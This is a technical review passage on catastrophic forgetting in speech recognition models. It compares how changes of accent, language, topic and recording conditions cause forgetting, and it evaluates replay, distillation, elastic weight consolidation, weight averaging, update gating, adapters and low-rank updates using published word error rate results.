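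In 2021, Chang and colleagues trained a CTC model of fixed size on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, then on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, then on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls. The table shows its word error rate (WER) in per cent after the last stage of training.

| Training | Wall Street Journal | LibriSpeech | Switchboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On each corpus alone | 14.2 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 18.9 |
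| Plain fine-tuning in sequence | 25.1 | 38.8 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| Joint training | 10.3 | 14.1 | 25.7 | 16.7 |

Error on the audiobooks nearly tripled, although the model had learned them more recently than the newspaper sentences. When Chang and colleagues added a separate language model trained on text from all three corpora, the gap between the fine-tuned model and the single-corpus model on audiobooks shrank only from 25.1 points to 20.6. But the calls were spontaneous, noisy and recorded at half the sampling rate of the other two corpora, so the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the forgetting.

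Houston and Kirchhoff designed their experiment to change only the dialect. They trained a model on 1,000 hours of American English telephone speech, then on 300 hours each of British, Australian and Indian English, in that order. WER on American English was 13.7% after the initial training, 21.1% after British English, 19.7% after Australian and 35.0% after Indian. The Indian English update also raised WER on British English from 24.9% to 50.6% and on Australian from 26.9% to 47.9%. Since each update used the same number of hours, the amount of data can't explain why Indian English caused so much more forgetting. Houston and Kirchhoff suspected that the Indian recordings had a very different sound quality, but they noted that Indian English always came last, and that only testing other orders could separate the effect of sound quality from that of order.

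### MoDiCoL: ten factors and four changes

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues built MoDiCoL, an 18.79-hour collection of recordings, to control such changes. It varies ten properties of a recording. Vocabulary, speaking style, age, accent, type of noise and level of noise have three levels each, while health, pauses, disfluencies (such as "um" and repeated words) and distance from the microphone have two. Covering every combination would take 11,664 conditions. The researchers reduced this to 108 conditions, with 75 recordings each, by using an orthogonal array, a standard table that balances the levels of each property against those of the others.

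They grouped the conditions into four tasks, each a different kind of change from a control set of clean audiobook recordings:

- Acoustic: babble or fan noise, different noise levels and greater distance
- Speaker: children, elderly people, people with speech impairments and new accents
- Linguistic: unscripted and conversational speech, and medical or air traffic control vocabulary
- Compound: several of these at once, such as an elderly speaker far from the microphone in a noisy room

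Training started from Whisper's English-only Small model and followed this order. Two more runs shuffled the first three tasks but kept the compound task last. The model trained on one recording at a time, using each once, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three orders.

| Method | Final average WER (%) | Loss on earlier domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
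| Plain fine-tuning | 34.14 ± 8.56 | 24.55 ± 10.99 |
| Holding encoder features near their old values | 34.28 ± 8.80 | 22.33 ± 13.32 |
| Updates at right angles to old gradients | 26.87 ± 9.84 | 12.16 ± 14.80 |
| Replay, 5% of old data | 25.75 ± 11.32 | 12.89 ± 14.99 |
| Replay, 10% of old data | 17.31 ± 0.48 | 1.78 ± 0.93 |
| Joint training | 27.24 ± 2.25 | not applicable |

The standard deviation of 10.99 across the three orders means that the largest and smallest values are at least 19 points apart. Plain fine-tuning therefore forgot far more in one order than in another, even though the recordings and the final task were the same. Part of that gap may be chance, because training on one recording at a time is unstable and a few utterances with invented text can change the mean WER a lot.

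The averages don't show which of the four changes caused the most forgetting, but the changes in error during training give some indication. Error on the control set stayed stable or fell under every method, including plain fine-tuning, so the model lost accuracy on the domains it had just learned. Training on the compound task mostly raised error on the speaker and linguistic tasks. On the acoustic task it sometimes restored lost accuracy, probably because the compound recordings also contain noise and distance. How much a new domain harms an old one depends partly on what the two have in common.

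Replay with 10% of the old data beat joint training by ten points, which is surprising because replay is meant to approximate joint training. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues conclude that training on the changes one after another helps the model, and every sequential method, even plain fine-tuning, did learn new tasks much better than the joint model. The single pass over the data probably also contributed, because joint training used each recording once, while replay reused its stored recordings in later tasks. Joint training for several passes might have closed the gap. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, which used full training on each corpus, joint training had by far the lowest average error.

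Synthetic speech accounts for 14.08 of the 18.79 hours. The researchers used a voice-cloning program to fill conditions that had no recordings, such as children or people with speech impairments talking about medicine. Where they also lacked a suitable voice to clone, they added tremor and similar distortions to healthy speech. These conditions are in the speaker, linguistic and compound tasks, so a change of speaker in MoDiCoL is partly a change from human to synthetic voices. The released Whisper model also had a lower mean WER on the synthetic recordings (69.97%) than on the real ones (86.32%). The ranking of methods may carry over to real speech, but the size of the losses is much less likely to.

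Orthogonal updates did better than keeping encoder features stable, which Pekarek Rosin and colleagues take as evidence that conflicting updates contribute to forgetting. However, the ten-point difference between the two methods is smaller than either standard deviation. Both methods protected only the encoder, so neither result covers damage to the decoder.

Their supporting measurement is even weaker evidence. The stored gradients of the different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, which they took to mean that the tasks use separate directions. But in a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, unrelated gradients are nearly always close to right angles. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own gradient measurements. And if the old and new gradients had stayed at right angles throughout training, a small step for one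 task would hardly have changed the loss on another.

### Accents, microphones and languages

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme made a cleaner comparison by training nearly the same 47-million-parameter recogniser on three sequences of domains. In each, it trained for 80 passes on the first domain and 10 on every later one. Two sequences began with the same 349,561 utterances of American English from Common Voice. One went on to the accents of England, Australia, India and Scotland, and the other to Russian, Dutch, Polish and Swedish. The third began with audiobooks and went on to recordings that differed in accent and microphone. In the table, starting error is the mean WER on the four new domains before the shared parameters had trained on any of them.

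| Change of domain | New utterances | Starting error (%) | Loss under plain fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accents | 254,581 | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| Accents and microphones | 55,079 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Languages | 257,640 | 37.0 | 14.2 |

The accent and language sequences started with the same domain and added almost the same amount of new data from the same collection, but adding languages caused four times as much forgetting. The error rate for English rose most, from 15.4% to 44.6%, and the rate for Russian rose from 26.3% to 47.1%. The rates for Dutch and Polish, which the model learned later, rose by only 4.4 and 2.4 points. Each language had its own output layer and word-piece embeddings, which training on other languages could not overwrite, so the forgetting came from changes to the 92% of parameters that all languages shared.

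Vander Eeckt and Van hamme attribute the higher loss in the middle row to the change of microphone, but the scores for the individual domains don't fit that explanation well. The last update kept the Indian accent and changed only the microphone, from a USB model to another type. Error on the Indian recordings made with the USB microphone went from 4.3% to 4.1%, so the model forgot nothing. The two Indian sets have the same number of utterances and may contain the same sentences, which would make this an easy case. The large losses were on British and American recordings, where the accent changed afterwards as well. The sequence still shows that about a fifth as many utterances can cause more than twice the loss, but those utterances were much longer, so the difference in hours of speech is smaller than the difference in counts.

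### Districts and languages in India

Javed and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale with NIRANTAR, a benchmark whose data arrived in batches over time. It holds 3,250 hours of read, unscripted and conversational speech in 22 Indian languages from 208 districts. Each district counts as a domain because accents, vocabulary and topics vary by district. For example, people talk about tea plantations in Assam and snow-capped mountains in Srinagar.

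The researchers split the data into 12 episodes in three ways. In the first, a base model learned 11 languages and each later episode added one more. In the second, the base model learned all 22 languages from half of their districts, and later episodes added the remaining districts. The third added languages and districts together. The model had 120 million parameters and a separate output head for each language.

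When languages were added one at a time, average error rose steadily under plain fine-tuning. Two methods that penalise changes to important parameters also struggled to retain the earlier languages, while replay with only 3% of the old data did far better. When only new districts were added, average error changed by about 1.5%, which Javed and colleagues attributed to the order of the batches. It fell over time with replay and with one of the penalty methods. That penalty method did poorly when languages were added, so a method's success with accents or regions is a poor predictor of how it will handle a new language.

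Besides involving a smaller change, the district version has the advantage that its episodes mix languages. The first update brought new districts for eight of the 22 languages, and a language that missed one episode usually came back in another, which works like replay. In the language version, a language never returned after its own episode. The gap between the two versions' results therefore reflects both the kind of change and how often old material recurs.

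The third version helps to separate the two because the kind of update changed during a single run. Average error rose over the first two episodes, when many new languages were added, and fell from the third onwards, when mostly districts were added. Javed and colleagues also tried three random orders of these episodes and got consistent average error and backward transfer, whereas results in MoDiCoL varied widely. Scale probably explains the difference. NIRANTAR has 50 hours of test speech, more than twice as much as the whole MoDiCoL collection, and most of its episodes contain several languages or districts.

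### New topics and new transcription habits

A change of topic can cause forgetting even when it only narrows what the model already covers. In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 38 hours of speech about banking, insurance and healthcare, then adapted it to another banking collection. The recogniser has a speech encoder, a small layer that converts the encoder's features, and a three-billion-parameter language model that writes the transcript. During adaptation, the researchers updated only small add-on modules in the language model.

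The study compared three kinds of adaptation. Paired adaptation used banking recordings with their transcripts. Text-only adaptation trained the language model to correct random spelling errors in transcripts, without any banking audio. Mixed adaptation combined the two.

Before adaptation, word error rate (WER) was 12.8% on the original three-topic test and 8.0% on the banking test. Paired adaptation with a fifth of the banking audio, about seven hours, improved the banking score but worsened the original one. Text-only and mixed adaptation also improved the banking score and worsened the original score less. However, text-only adaptation improved banking less, reaching a WER of 6.38%, compared with 4.55% for paired adaptation with all the banking audio.

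Replay of original-domain data may account for much of the advantage that text-only and mixed adaptation had over paired adaptation. In those two methods, half of every batch came from the original domain, and some of that half was original audio with its transcripts. Paired adaptation used banking data alone. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that audio causes forgetting and text doesn't. A paired run with the same share of original recordings would have separated the effect of audio from the effect of replay.

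Moving to disfluent speech changes both the sound and the expected transcript. In *Learning to Hear Hesitation*, Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper's English-only Small model to mark filler words, repetitions, interruptions and pauses, which it normally leaves out. They first used 11.79 hours of speech by Malaysian university students. With plain fine-tuning, WER on the students fell from 15.97% to 12.21%, while WER on LibriSpeech audiobooks rose from 3.47% to 5.06%. They removed the markers before scoring, so the rise reflects errors in the words themselves.

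A model from this first stage was then trained on about 34 hours of English speech from elderly people with dementia and people with mild cognitive impairment. Plain fine-tuning raised its LibriSpeech error to 8.37%, more than double the original figure.

Weight averaging kept LibriSpeech error at 3.41% after the first stage and 4.68% after the last. In the first stage it also had the lowest error on the students' speech, at 9.64%, but it did not learn to write the markers. The methods that reliably learned to write them in that stage all had larger increases in LibriSpeech error. Some of the forgetting in this experiment may therefore come from learning new transcription conventions, separately from the new voices.

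### Type of change, distance and amount of training

Across these experiments, the best single predictor of the loss is the type of change, in particular whether the new data are in another language. The strongest evidence comes from the Common Voice sequences, which kept the first domain and the amount of new data nearly equal. The amount of new data doesn't predict the loss across types of change. The accent sequence had almost five times as many new utterances as the one with new accents and microphones, though shorter ones, and its loss was 3.6 points, compared with 9.0.

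Within one type of change, forgetting depends heavily on the amount of new training data. In *Unified Gradient Projection*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper Small on four amounts of Swahili, Persian and Arabic data and measured the rise in error on English, French and Russian.

| Hours per new language | Rise in error on old languages (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 63.9 |
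| 30 | 112.4 |
| 50 | 112.1 |

Training on five hours of data per language was enough to cause severe forgetting, and training on 30 hours roughly tripled it. Forgetting then levelled off, with the model making more errors on the old languages than there were words in the reference transcripts. More hours would normally mean more training steps too, so the figures don't separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training.

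Forgetting also depended on the starting model. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Whisper on five other languages, error on the old languages rose by 54.4 points for Small, 89.8 for Medium and 9.0 for Large. They updated all of Small but froze the encoder in the other two, so only Medium and Large are directly comparable. The increase for Medium was about ten times that for Large, so results from one model size may not predict forgetting in another.

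The learning rate can matter more than all of these factors. Wang and colleagues adapted three recognisers built on large language models, Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM, to five Chinese dialects. They froze the parts that process sound and trained each model for one pass over 250,000 utterances at each of three learning rates. At 0.00001, FireRed-LLM learned the dialects while its error on Mandarin stayed almost unchanged, and the other two models lost a little accuracy on Mandarin. At 0.0001, FireRed-LLM and Qwen3-ASR were about as accurate on the dialects as at the lower rate, but their Mandarin was lastingly damaged, and MiMo-Audio failed on both the dialects and Mandarin. At 0.001, all three models failed. The data were the same each time, so the tenfold increase from the lowest rate made FireRed-LLM and Qwen3-ASR forget more without learning the dialects any better.

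Error in the 0.0001 runs also rose sharply within the first few updates and then largely recovered, much like the stability gap in image classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested whether this early spike causes the lasting damage by changing the first 70 updates to prevent the spike, then returning to ordinary training. Error on Mandarin still drifted up towards the same degraded level. Smoothing out the start of training may therefore spare users a period of high error without protecting the old domain.

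Learning rate and number of passes may also explain why two studies of the same Whisper model got different results on read speech. In MoDiCoL, one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001 did not worsen recognition of the clean audiobook recordings. Kordt and colleagues used ten passes at twice that rate, and error on LibriSpeech more than doubled. The recordings differed too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

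The distance between the old and new domains is the hardest predictor to use, because there is no agreed way to measure it. The model's error on the new domain before training is an easy substitute, and it correctly ranks the three sequences from Vander Eeckt and Van hamme by how much was forgotten. But three sequences are very few, and in the banking experiment, paired adaptation caused forgetting even though the new domain started with a lower error than the original one. The old domains therefore need testing even when the starting error is low.

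## Methods that reduce forgetting when the domains are known

Fine-tuning worsens recognition on old domains because each step follows only the gradient of the new domain's loss. A developer can include the old loss by also training on a few old recordings, approximate it with a penalty on parameter changes, shrink the update afterwards, or restrict the changes that training can make. All these methods assume that the boundaries between domains are marked in the data, because the developer has to store, measure or average something at each boundary. The methods can also be used to test whether interference explains forgetting. If it does, a method should protect old domains to the extent that it keeps the update out of directions in which the old loss rises steeply.

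### Replay and distillation

Replay adds a batch of stored old recordings to each batch of new ones and trains on both losses together:

L = L_new + λ · L_stored

The stored batch estimates the gradient on old speech, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. However, a model with millions of parameters can memorise a few hundred recordings. Their loss and gradient then fall to nearly zero, and they stop protecting against forgetting even if the loss on other old speech is rising.

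Distillation replaces the correct transcript with the output of a frozen copy of the model from before the update. Suppose the old model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.6, "Hannah" 0.3 and all other pieces 0.1 together. Ordinary training pushes "Anna" towards 1, while distillation pushes the new model towards the old model's whole set of probabilities. Its loss at each output position is

−Σ p_old · log p_new, summed over all word pieces

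which is smallest when the two models agree. They do agree when the update begins, so distillation has no effect until the new model starts to drift. A developer can calculate this loss on stored old recordings or, if none are left, on the new domain's recordings.

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme compared ten methods on Dutch speech in 2022. They left out the most spontaneous speech from a 900-hour corpus and split the rest by the speakers' dialect into four domains: a main group from the Netherlands, a main group from Belgium, and then the remaining speakers from each country. For methods that use old recordings, they stored 500 utterances per finished domain, which came to 0.6% of the old data by the fourth update. The table shows results after all four domains. The last column shows how well each method learned new domains relative to plain fine-tuning, and a negative figure means worse.

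| Method | Average WER (%) | Backward transfer (points) | Learning of new domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training from scratch | 21.3 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training, continued from the previous model | 21.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Distillation on stored recordings | 25.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Replay with a reduced weight | 25.8 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Gradient projection | 26.1 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
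| Distillation on new recordings | 26.6 | −3.3 | +0.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.3 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain replay | 28.0 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 28.3 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

Plain replay did worse than no protection because the model memorised the stored recordings. After the first update, its WER was 0.0% on those recordings and 32.7% on the test set. Distillation on the same recordings left their WER almost unchanged, at 10.5%, and gave 29.4% on the test set. Distillation probably avoided memorisation because the old model's output contained errors, so matching it did not train the new model to reproduce the stored transcripts exactly.

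Gradient projection, the angle check described earlier, uses the stored recordings only to correct steps that conflict with the old gradient. If the gradient is (1, 3) for the new domain and (2, −1) for the old one, the step becomes (1.4, 2.8), which is at right angles to the old gradient. The check is exact only for the stored recordings, not for old speech in general. The model still reduced its WER on those recordings to 2.6%, while its WER on the test set rose to 31.0%.

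At the fourth update, the stored speech took up 2.24 times as much space as the 105 MB model, while all the data would have taken up about 260 times as much. When Vander Eeckt and Van hamme limited the store to 500 utterances in total, the average word error rate with distillation rose only from 25.0% to 25.2%.

Replay needs more stored recordings when the old domain is more varied. In Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's 2026 experiments, storing 200 utterances reduced forgetting by only about a fifth over a sequence of five English accents. Storing the same number over a sequence of accents and microphones improved backward transfer from −9.0 to −1.1 points. The English-accent domain in the first sequence had 1,800 speakers and about nine words per utterance. A comparable domain in the second had 211 speakers and 35 words per utterance, so each stored recording represented the old domain much better.

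### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old recordings during the update. Before the old data disappear, the developer runs them through the model and calculates the gradient for each one. The average squared gradient of parameter i, F_i, estimates how sharply the old loss curves along it. Training on the new domain then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

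where θ* stands for the parameters before the update. Changing a parameter with a large F_i is expensive, and changing one with a small F_i costs almost nothing. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the method by analogy with the mammalian brain, where learning a task makes some synapses less changeable.

The penalty is the curvature formula for the old loss without the interactions between parameters. In the earlier two-parameter example, which has no interactions, EWC with λ = 1 reaches the same point as joint training. When parameters interact, EWC can restrict changes far more than necessary. Suppose the old loss is 5(a − b)², which depends only on the difference between a and b, and the new loss is lowest at (1, 1). Moving both parameters from 0 to 1 would not increase the old loss. But F is 10 for each parameter, so EWC stops at about (0.09, 0.09),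 where 83% of the new loss remains.

Something similar may have happened in the Dutch study. EWC had the least forgetting of any method but also the worst learning, and its average WER of 28.3% was one percentage point higher than plain fine-tuning's. Two related methods that estimate some of the interactions averaged 27.7% and 27.8%, which was still worse than plain fine-tuning. They also needed as much storage as 22 to 32 models.

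Vander Eeckt and Van hamme suspect a more basic problem: varieties of one language rely on the same important parameters, so the model can either change them and forget or keep them fixed and learn little. Results on the third domain support this. Its speakers resembled those of the first, so training on them should have improved both domains, but the penalty limited changes to the parameters they shared.

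A badly chosen λ probably doesn't explain the failure. The study first trained the model for five passes without a penalty. It then repeated the training with a large λ, dividing λ by ten until the penalised model improved at least 85% as much on the new domain. However, it kept this λ for later updates while adding each domain's F to the previous total, so the penalty grew stronger each time.

### Where EWC has worked

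EWC has done better in some other experiments. In *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2022), Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues adapted a voice assistant's recogniser to the parts of the United States where it made the most errors. They divided the country into 126 regions, pretrained the model on 10,000 hours of speech from everywhere, and fine-tuned it on another 10,000 hours from the 35 worst regions. With EWC, error fell by a relative 3.2% in the worst region and 1.3% over all users. Plain fine-tuning reduced error by 2.9% and 1.1%, so it caused no forgetting on average either. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to pretraining data that already contained speech from the worst regions.

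Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, fine-tuned Whisper Small on ten successive batches of children's conversations. Each batch had about 12 hours of speech, and roughly half its speakers had appeared in earlier batches. WER on the test set was 21.42% after the first batch. After the tenth, it was 22.27% with plain fine-tuning and 21.11% with EWC, which is 5.21% lower in relative terms. Synaptic intelligence, a related penalty, did almost as well. It estimates a parameter's importance from how much changes to that parameter reduced the loss during training, so it needs no separate run over the old data. But the children were all in grades 3 to 5 and the batches were very similar. EWC's test error was also 21.11% after every batch from the fifth to the tenth, which suggests that the model had almost stopped changing.

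Wu (2023) reports much greater success in *Distilling and Forgetting in Large Pre-Trained Models*. Wu fine-tuned Whisper's smallest model on English meetings and calculated the importance weights from French audiobooks.

| Test recordings | Released model: WER (%) | Plain fine-tuning: WER (%) | EWC: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (the new domain) | 27.74 | 20.59 | 21.80 |
| French audiobooks | 37.15 | 59.93 | 38.06 |
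| Audiobooks in seven languages other than English, average | 35.67 | 57.86 | 43.32 |
| English audiobooks | 12.21 | 18.40 | 19.09 |
| English TED talks | 5.16 | 6.49 | 7.27 |

EWC prevented nearly all the forgetting on French, and its WER on the meetings was only 1.2 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. It also protected languages not used to calculate the weights, especially German, where the WER was 35.79% instead of 61.92%. On the two other English domains, the WER was slightly higher than with plain fine-tuning. When Wu calculated the weights from the meetings, as someone without old data might do, EWC merely slowed the fine-tuning, and its results lay along the same line as those of plain fine-tuning stopped early.

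How much the model still had to learn explains the successes and failures better than how similar the domains were. Similarity doesn't separate them, since the American regions and the children's batches were at least as alike as the Dutch domains. Fine-tuning changed error by about 1% overall in the American study and by less than a point in the children's study. Whisper already recognized English well when Wu adapted it to meetings. There was much more to learn in the Dutch study, since EWC's learning of new domains fell 4.8 points short of fine-tuning's. Javed and colleagues' results in India also fit, because a penalty method worked when new districts were added but did poorly when whole languages were. This is an inference, because no experiment has varied the amount to be learned while keeping everything else the same.

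### Weight averaging and model editing

Weight averaging leaves the fine-tuning itself unprotected. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, fine-tune a copy of the model on the new domain and then combine it with the original, parameter by parameter:

θ_t = (1 − η) · θ_(t−1) + η · θ̃_t

Here θ_(t−1) is the model before domain t, θ̃_t is the fine-tuned copy, and η lies between 0 and 1. If η is 1/2, each new domain gets half the weight, and the weights of earlier models halve with every update. If η is 1/t, the result is the mean of all the models so far, so every domain counts equally.

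The curvature formula shows why averaging can work. If both losses are bowl-shaped, going a fraction η of the way causes η² of the damage to the old domain but removes 1 − (1 − η)² of the new loss. Halfway along, as in the earlier two-parameter example, each loss is a quarter of its worst value. The table gives results for averaging on six English accents and five languages, with 47-million-parameter recognisers.

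| Method | Six accents: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Five languages: average WER (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model per domain | 13.14 | 0.0 | 16.97 | 0.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.25 | −2.5 | 34.73 | −22.2 |
| Distillation on new recordings | 14.88 | −2.3 | 32.93 | −21.1 |
| Replay, 2,000 utterances | 14.20 | −1.3 | 23.65 | −8.1 |
| Averaging, η = 1/2 | 13.94 | −0.8 | 21.76 | −4.8 |
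| Averaging, η = 1/t | 13.72 | −0.1 | 20.28 | −1.2 |
| Averaging, η = 1/t, with distillation | 13.72 | −0.1 | 19.54 | −0.9 |

Averaging, which stores no utterances, had lower error than replay from 2,000 stored utterances. Adding distillation to the fine-tuning step helped when the domains were languages, where forgetting was severe, but made no difference when they were accents.

However, a weight of 1/t leaves less and less room for new domains. By the fifth domain, the model moves only a fifth of the way to the fine-tuned weights, which removes 36% of the new domain's loss if the loss is quadratic. Russian, the fifth language, ended with an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 11.0% for plain fine-tuning. The same effect appeared in the microphone sequence, where the error rate on Indian-accented recordings was 12.2% instead of 4.9%.

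In 2024, Kulshreshtha, Dingliwal and colleagues proposed sequential model editing in *Sequential Editing for Lifelong Training of Speech Recognition Models*. They subtract the old parameters from the fine-tuned ones, multiply the difference by a scaling factor and add it to the old model. This is the same calculation as weight averaging with a fixed η, which they set to 0.4. In a second version, they also set the smallest changes to zero and multiplied the rest by 0.6.

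With a CTC recogniser and six English accents, the first version had an average WER of 10.2% and the second 9.5%, compared with 11.2% for plain fine-tuning and 9.4% for joint training, so discarding small changes seems useful. But the comparison doesn't include averaging with a weight of 1/t, and every model used a small language model built from the text of all six accents, including those still to come. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors at the second update, 0.2 worked better than the 0.4 they had fixed at the first.

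Both methods average models along a sequence of updates, whereas Plantinga and colleagues also averaged models they had tuned separately. In either case, averaging scales every change in the model by the same factor, whether or not that change harms the old domains.

### Filtering the update

Two methods from January 2026 shrink some parts of an update and keep others. One is inverse-Hessian regularisation, the curvature correction described earlier. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme measure the old loss on the most recent domain while its recordings are still available. They apply the correction once, after fine-tuning, and scale each layer's update back to at least its original length. EWC restrains the parameters throughout training and can shrink the whole update to almost nothing.

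The method's main overhead is storing the curvature. One of the larger weight matrices in the recogniser has 2,048 rows and 256 columns, or 524,288 parameters, so its full table of second derivatives would have 275 billion entries. The method approximates this table by combining two smaller matrices, one for the rows and one for the columns, with 4.3 million entries in total. That is still eight times the size of the weight matrix, but the storage doesn't grow with the number of domains because each new estimate replaces the last.

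The other method filters the update with a handful of stored recordings. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme first fine-tune the model normally, then decompose the change in each weight matrix into pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input, v_i, and produces one pattern in its output, u_i, with strength s_i. They multiply each piece by a gate between 0 and 1. They start the gates near 0 and train only the gates, using new recordings together with replay and distillation on the stored ones. There are about 44,200 gates, compared with 42.4 million weights in the matrices they control, which makes it much harder for the model to memorise the stored recordings.

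| Method | Five accents: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Accents and microphones: average WER (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.07 | −3.6 | 12.43 | −9.0 |
| Weight averaging, η = 1/t | 13.71 | −0.3 | 8.97 | −0.1 |
| Inverse-Hessian regularisation | 13.32 | −0.1 | 7.40 | −1.4 |
| Gates, one stored utterance per domain | 13.33 | −0.7 | 7.62 | −1.3 |
| Gates, 20 stored utterances in total | 13.18 | −0.6 | 7.70 | −1.1 |
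| Replay, 200 stored utterances | 14.54 | −2.9 | 6.43 | −1.1 |
| A separate model per domain | 12.17 | 0.0 | 5.23 | 0.0 |

On the accents, gating with one old utterance per domain beat ordinary replay with 200 utterances, and even with 2,000. On the microphone sequence, whose long recordings suit replay, ordinary replay with 200 utterances had the lowest error of any single model. Averaging led to the least forgetting there, but the model learned too little. Both new methods led to slightly more forgetting than averaging but much more learning.

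The learned gates show which parts of an update harm the old domains. After the first change of accent, nearly all the gates were close to 0 or 1. At most about 13% had intermediate values in the output layers, and under 3% did elsewhere. The gates therefore kept or blocked most pieces of the update almost entirely, whereas averaging keeps part of every piece. They blocked more than half of the pieces in the encoder and kept most of those in the output layer. This fits the earlier finding that most forgetting within one language happens in the encoder, but the blocked changes may simply have been of little use to the new accent.

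Storing more speech didn't always help. On the accents, 200 utterances gave a worse average than 20, because the stronger pull towards the old domains closed the gates further and the model learned Indian and Scottish English less well. In the language sequence, 20 utterances gave 22.93%, which was not significantly better than weight averaging's 23.22%, probably because the five languages had too little in common for four or five utterances each to represent them. Storing 50 utterances gave 22.60%, a significant improvement.

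### Adapters and low-rank updates

An adapter is a small network that a developer inserts into a trained model and trains on a new domain while the original parameters stay frozen. If each domain has its own adapter, switching the adapters off restores the old model exactly, so there is no forgetting as long as the domain of the audio is known. An adapter that stays on for all audio can cause forgetting like any other change to the model.

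Majumdar, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Damage Control During Domain Adaptation for Transducer Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested adapters in this second way. They started from a transducer trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and placed adapters in its encoder, its text-tracking network or its joint network. They chose the training settings with a score that multiplies the relative improvement on the new domain by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as error on the audiobooks rises by three points. The factor is 0.82 for a rise of 0.54 points and 0.33 for a rise of two points.

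Full fine-tuning on eleven groups of British and Irish speakers under this rule raised error on the harder audiobooks from 5.11% to 7.11%, compared with 5.65% for encoder adapters and 5.40% for joint-network adapters. The adapters also learned less. Error on Irish men fell from 20.69% to 11.58% after full fine-tuning, but only to 15.86% with encoder adapters and 18.76% with joint-network adapters.

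The second new domain was one-second recordings of single words, which are very unlike audiobooks. When Majumdar and colleagues chose encoder adapters by considering only the new task, accuracy on it rose from 60% to 93%, but audiobook error rose from 5.12% to 18.17%. Adapters of this kind hold roughly half a percent of the model's parameters or less, so even a small module can cause a lot of forgetting. With the scoring rule, audiobook error was 6.24% and accuracy on single words was 81%. The rule requires some old recordings for testing, but none for training.

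Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix:

W_new = W_old + B · A

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 20, the low-rank matrices B and A together have 30,720, about 5% as many. Developers use low-rank fine-tuning to save memory, and it seems reasonable to expect it to preserve old knowledge too.

In their June 2026 study, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme found the opposite. They used the 367-million-parameter multilingual recogniser from the worked example of backward transfer, again with English, German and Spanish as the old domains. The first experiment added Netherlands Dutch and then Flemish. The second added Flemish and then strongly dialectal Flemish, on which the released model had a WER of 86.0%.

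| Method | Parameters trained (millions) | Dutch, then Flemish: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Flemish, then dialect: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | WER on dialect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 244.8 | 28.94 | −18.2 | 48.95 | −41.0 | 29.7 |
| Low-rank | 9.3 | 43.66 | −35.7 | 74.70 | −72.5 | 29.9 |
| Low-rank with EWC | 9.3 | 30.21 | −18.6 | 40.06 | −26.1 | 43.7 |
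| Low-rank with averaging | 9.3 | 19.64 | −3.6 | 26.58 | −4.8 | 57.1 |
| Weakest directions only | 8.9 | 18.33 | −1.9 | 24.82 | −2.2 | 59.2 |
| A separate model per domain | 244.8 | 14.38 | 0.0 | 16.17 | 0.0 | 29.7 |

In the first experiment, low-rank updates caused about twice as much forgetting as full fine-tuning while learning the new domains about as well. In the second, they left the model with a WER of 100% on German and 98% on Spanish. The number of trained parameters evidently doesn't predict forgetting. According to the curvature formula, the damage depends on how far and in which direction the weights move, and a low-rank update can move them a long way in a damaging direction. The study doesn't report how far the weights moved, so the effects of distance and direction can't be separated.

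Averaging removed 90% of the forgetting that low-rank updates caused in the first experiment. In the second, it also undid about half of the improvement that low-rank updates had made on dialect speech, where WER was still 57.1%.

### The weakest directions of a matrix

The last method in the table combines averaging with a limit on which parts of the weights an update can change. It applies the singular value decomposition to the model's existing weights, not to their change. Pieces with a large s_i affect the layer's output much more than pieces with a small s_i. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme freeze the strongest 60% of each weight matrix's pieces and train only a matrix that mixes the weakest 40% with one another. This mixing is approximately a rotation, so it rearranges the weak pieces without greatly changing their overall strength. After each domain, they average the result with the previous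 model and decompose the averaged weights, so a piece that has become strong moves into the frozen part.

Variants in the first experiment show which of these choices mattered:

| Variant | Average WER (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest directions, with averaging | 18.33 | −1.9 |
| Weakest directions, no averaging | 19.16 | −3.3 |
| Strongest directions, with averaging | 19.22 | −2.7 |
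| Strongest directions, no averaging | 44.49 | −36.4 |
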